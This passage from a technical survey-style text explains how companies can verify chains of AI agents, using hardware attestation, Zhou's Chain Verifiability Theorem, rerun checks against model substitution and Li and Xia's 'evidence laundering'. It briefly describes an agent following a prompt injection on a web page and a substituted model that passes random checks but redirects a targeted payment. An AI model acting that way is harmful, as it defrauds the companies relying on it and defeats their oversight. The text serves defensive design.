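*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, covers six platforms that protect different amounts of a system. Intel SGX protects selected parts of one program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which suits a complete agent but includes more code that could contain a flaw. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor, where a large model does most of its computation. In one set of measurements, this reduced throughput by only 4% to 8%.

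Hardware attestation would help with the list of parents in a label chain. B could use a protected area to run the program that keeps the list and to store its signing key. A could then check that the expected program was running, and B's administrators could not quietly replace it. A would still need to know what the measurement, a hash of the program, stands for. This requires A to have examined the program or to trust an auditor who has, and every new version has a new hash.

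The evidence covers the program, not the truth of its input. If page C contains a prompt injection and the model follows the attacker's instruction, the summariser's code is still exactly what A expected and the measurement still matches.

Forough and colleagues also list several practical gaps. An attacker may be able to restore a protected program to an earlier saved state, so that it runs correctly on old data. If B's program were restored to its January records, it could confirm an account that B closed in May. Timing and memory access patterns can leak secrets. Tools, storage and network connections often lie outside the protected area, so a check on the summariser does not cover the program that fetched page C.

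### Why two checks do not add up to one

B may pass part of its work to another company. Say that E runs a service that reads web pages, B's agent uses it, and both run in protected hardware. A checks B's attestation, and B checks E's. It is tempting to conclude that A can now rely on E, but B's check may not have tested what A needs to know:

- B may accept any version of E's software, while A would accept only one that keeps a list of its sources.
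- B may have checked E at 9:00, and E may have installed new software at 10:00.
- B may have checked E and then taken the account number from somewhere else.
- A may have accepted B as a supplier without accepting B's judgement of other companies' software, a distinction that Jaggard and colleagues build into their logic.

Forough and colleagues write that whether A can rely on E depends on what each attestation claims, how the parties have delegated authority, and whether anyone authorized B to attest on E's behalf. They found no complete method for combining attestations along a chain that also handles data origin, freshness, revocation and the limits of delegation. Omega, which they consider one of the more complete systems, puts a hash of an agent's full software configuration into its messages so that other agents can check that configuration, but it does not fully solve freshness or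 tracing data over long chains.

A can verify more if B forwards E's signed attestation with the result. A can then compare E's measurement with its own list of acceptable software and check that the attestation is recent. E's protected program also has to sign the hash of the result, because otherwise B could attach a genuine attestation to text from another source. As in DKIM2, A can then check the evidence itself. However, E loses some privacy, and A has to keep a list of acceptable software for companies with which it has no contract.

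### One unverifiable agent in a chain

Zhou proves a result about such chains that does not depend on hardware. In his model, a person or organisation, v₀, starts a task, and agents pass it along:

v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → ... → vₙ

An agent is verifiable if somebody can confirm that its declared model produced its output. The verifier may use hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof, or may rerun the model on the recorded input and compare the answers. Let k be the position of the first unverifiable agent. Under the Chain Verifiability Theorem, if k < n, nobody can trace the output of any agent after vₖ back to a legitimate computation that began with v₀, even if every later agent is individually verifiable.

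In a chain of four agents, the first plans a search, the second reads page C, the third writes a summary and the fourth prepares a payment. The second is unverifiable, so it may have run a different model and produced a false text. Rerunning the third agent confirms that it summarised that text faithfully, and rerunning the fourth confirms that it used the summary correctly, but neither check verifies the text's origin. The same argument applies to every later step, which gives the proof by induction.

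The theorem does not cover the last agent. If only vₙ is unverifiable, then k = n, and Zhou's definition gives a completely verifiable chain the same value. A verifier therefore has to check the last agent separately. Missing records do similar damage. If nobody recorded what v₂ sent to v₃, a verifier has no authentic input for a new run of v₃, so the usable length of the chain is

min(position of the first unverifiable agent, position of the first missing record)

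The result depends on the assumptions that attackers may control agents but not the people and organisations that start tasks, and that attackers cannot forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. Checking by re-running also requires the sender of each message to have signed it, since a dishonest agent could otherwise invent an input that justifies its output. The verifier also needs access to the same version of the model.

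The theorem is about tracing where an output came from, so an output after the break can still be correct. A could confirm the account number by calling B, whatever happened along the chain. Zhou similarly allows for a checkpoint, such as human review, after which a new verifiable stretch can begin. A complete chain does not make a result true either, because page C may be false.

Rerunning a model to check that it produced an answer works only if the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Zhou sent 100 prompts ten times each to models from seven providers, using the settings that should produce the least variation, and measured the share of matching characters. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 only 0.169, while answers from different models averaged 0.114. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence that another model was substituted for Haiku, but weak evidence that one was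 substituted for Kimi. Zhou recommends using the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain, where a failure affects every later agent. The tested models all predate the current generation, so the ranking may have changed.

Random checks can limit how often a substituted model behaves differently. If n independent checks all pass, then with confidence 1 − α the share of ordinary prompts on which the substitute would fail the comparison is at most

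ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 50 checks and 99% confidence, ε is about 9%, and with 500 checks it is about 0.9%. ε limits how often a substitute misbehaves, but not how much harm it does. A substitute that misbehaves only when someone asks about B's bank account could pass all 500 checks and still redirect an important payment.

Zhou measured the time that his system adds to a tool call:

| Part of the check | Milliseconds |
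|---|---|
| Reading the request | 0.02 |
| Verifying the chain of certificates | 0.097 |
| Comparing the lists of tools | less than 0.001 |
| Checking the access token | 0.05 |
| Adding a signed record to the log | 0.448 |
| Total | about 0.62 |

An ordinary call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, so the added time is about 0.1% to 1.2%. But the table leaves out running the model again, which is the check that the theorem is about. A new run takes roughly as much computation as the original, so an operator who verified every answer this way would about double the computation. Zhou estimates that a cryptographic proof of a large model's whole computation takes about 120 seconds. His faster proof takes 0.17 seconds for an answer of about a thousand characters, but it proves only that two texts are similar, and the verifier has to trust whoever produced the second text.

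### Evidence laundering

All these attestations share a weakness that Li and Xia call evidence laundering. A compromised program can sign a false account in the correct format, and the signature makes the account look more reliable than it is. B's software might record a telephone call that nobody made. It might leave out a second call, in which the payee denied knowing about the new account. It might also send A and an auditor different histories, each with a valid signature.

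Protected hardware reduces the opportunity for false statements to be signed but does not eliminate it, because an attested program will still sign "confirmed by telephone" if an employee clicks the wrong button.

Li and Xia separate several properties that a reader might merge into the word "verified". Four of them are most relevant to B's record that an employee confirmed the account on Monday:

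| Property | Question about B's record | How a record with this property can still mislead A |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did B's finance department issue it? | The department may be mistaken |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed it since? | It may have been false from the start |
| Acceptability | Do A's rules accept such a record from this issuer for this purpose? | A's rules may be too lenient |
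| Sufficiency | Is there enough evidence for this decision, including signs of anything missing? | All the accepted sources may be wrong together |

A signature helps with the first two rows. The third depends on the policy A sets, and the fourth on what is at stake. One signed record from B may be enough to change a delivery date but not to redirect €200,000. Li and Xia also treat legal effect as a separate question, so the fact that A's software accepts a record does not by itself determine who bears the loss if the payment goes wrong.

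Their first remedy is evidence that the producer, B, does not control. A can ask the bank whether the account belongs to B, since a break-in at B would not change the bank's answer. An auditor can also help, but should state what they examined, over what period and on what assumptions. "B's process is sound" is weaker evidence than "we compared 50 of B's confirmations from March with its telephone records".

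The other party to a transaction often already holds a useful record. If A's agent signs a statement that it blocked a payment, but the bank has a record that the money left the account, the two records conflict. In Li and Xia's design, each party adds its own signed records and cannot overwrite anyone else's. To correct or dispute a record, someone adds a new one that identifies the old one. An investigator can therefore see the disagreement instead of only the last editor's version. The method depends on the second party having observed the event, so the bank can confirm that money moved but not what an employee at B heard on the telephone.

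Revocation limits the damage once somebody discovers a false record. B should state which record it is withdrawing and from what time, and A should judge a past payment by the record's status at the time of payment as well as its status today. A's policy must also cover what to do when B's revocation service does not respond. Li and Xia suggest refusing, holding or escalating the action, or continuing for a limited time and checking later. For a change of bank details, A should hold the payment, because an attacker who can interrupt the service could otherwise keep a withdrawn record in use.

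A stolen trust-root key is harder to deal with, because the thief can use it to make unauthorised signers look valid. A cannot rely on an announcement signed with the stolen key, so the two companies need a separate channel, such as a meeting or a telephone call, to distribute the replacement key. A also has to review the decisions it made while the thief may have had the key.

The last remedy is a right to challenge. The companies agree in advance where a party can contest a record, what evidence it must provide, when the other side must answer and who decides if they still disagree. The challenge and the decision stay on file next to the disputed record. This gives B a reason to be careful and A a way to recover its money. But a dispute can take weeks, while an agent can pay an invoice in seconds and the recipient can empty the account the same day. A should therefore delay large payments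 to new accounts long enough for somebody to object.

These remedies make a false account harder to maintain, but they fail if every source A accepts is colluding, as Li and Xia acknowledge. The remedies would also fail if all of those sources had copied the account number from page C.
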